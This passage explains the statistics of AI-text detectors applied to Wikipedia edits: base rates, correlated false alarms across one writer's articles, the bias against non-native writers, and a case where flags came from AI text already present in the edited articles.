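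A detector is therefore more useful on articles that already look suspicious for another reason. If half of those articles are machine-written, 99 percent of the detector's alarms are correct at the strict threshold and 95 percent at the loose one. But the other reason must be independent of the detector. If an editor picks out articles for their chatbot-like style and the detector responds to the same style, the human-written articles in that selection are the ones it is most likely to misclassify. A reference to a nonexistent book or an impossible editing speed is a better basis for the initial selection.

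Accusations are riskier than deletions because they follow a person from article to article. If the detector's errors are independent, someone who writes 50 articles without any AI has a 39 percent chance of at least one false alarm at the strict threshold and a 92 percent chance at the loose one. The errors probably aren't independent, because a person's style is similar in every article, so some people would never trigger the detector and others would trigger it repeatedly. Some detectors have flagged non-native writers far more often than native ones. Five flags on one editor's articles may be the same mistake repeated, so they shouldn't count as five independent pieces of evidence.

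A correct flag for AI-generated text can still implicate the wrong person. Whitney Lew James, who teaches first-year writing at the University of Notre Dame, found that some of the flags on her students' work came from AI-generated text that was already in the Wikipedia articles they were editing. The page history can settle such cases because it records who added each sentence, which features of the text can't show.
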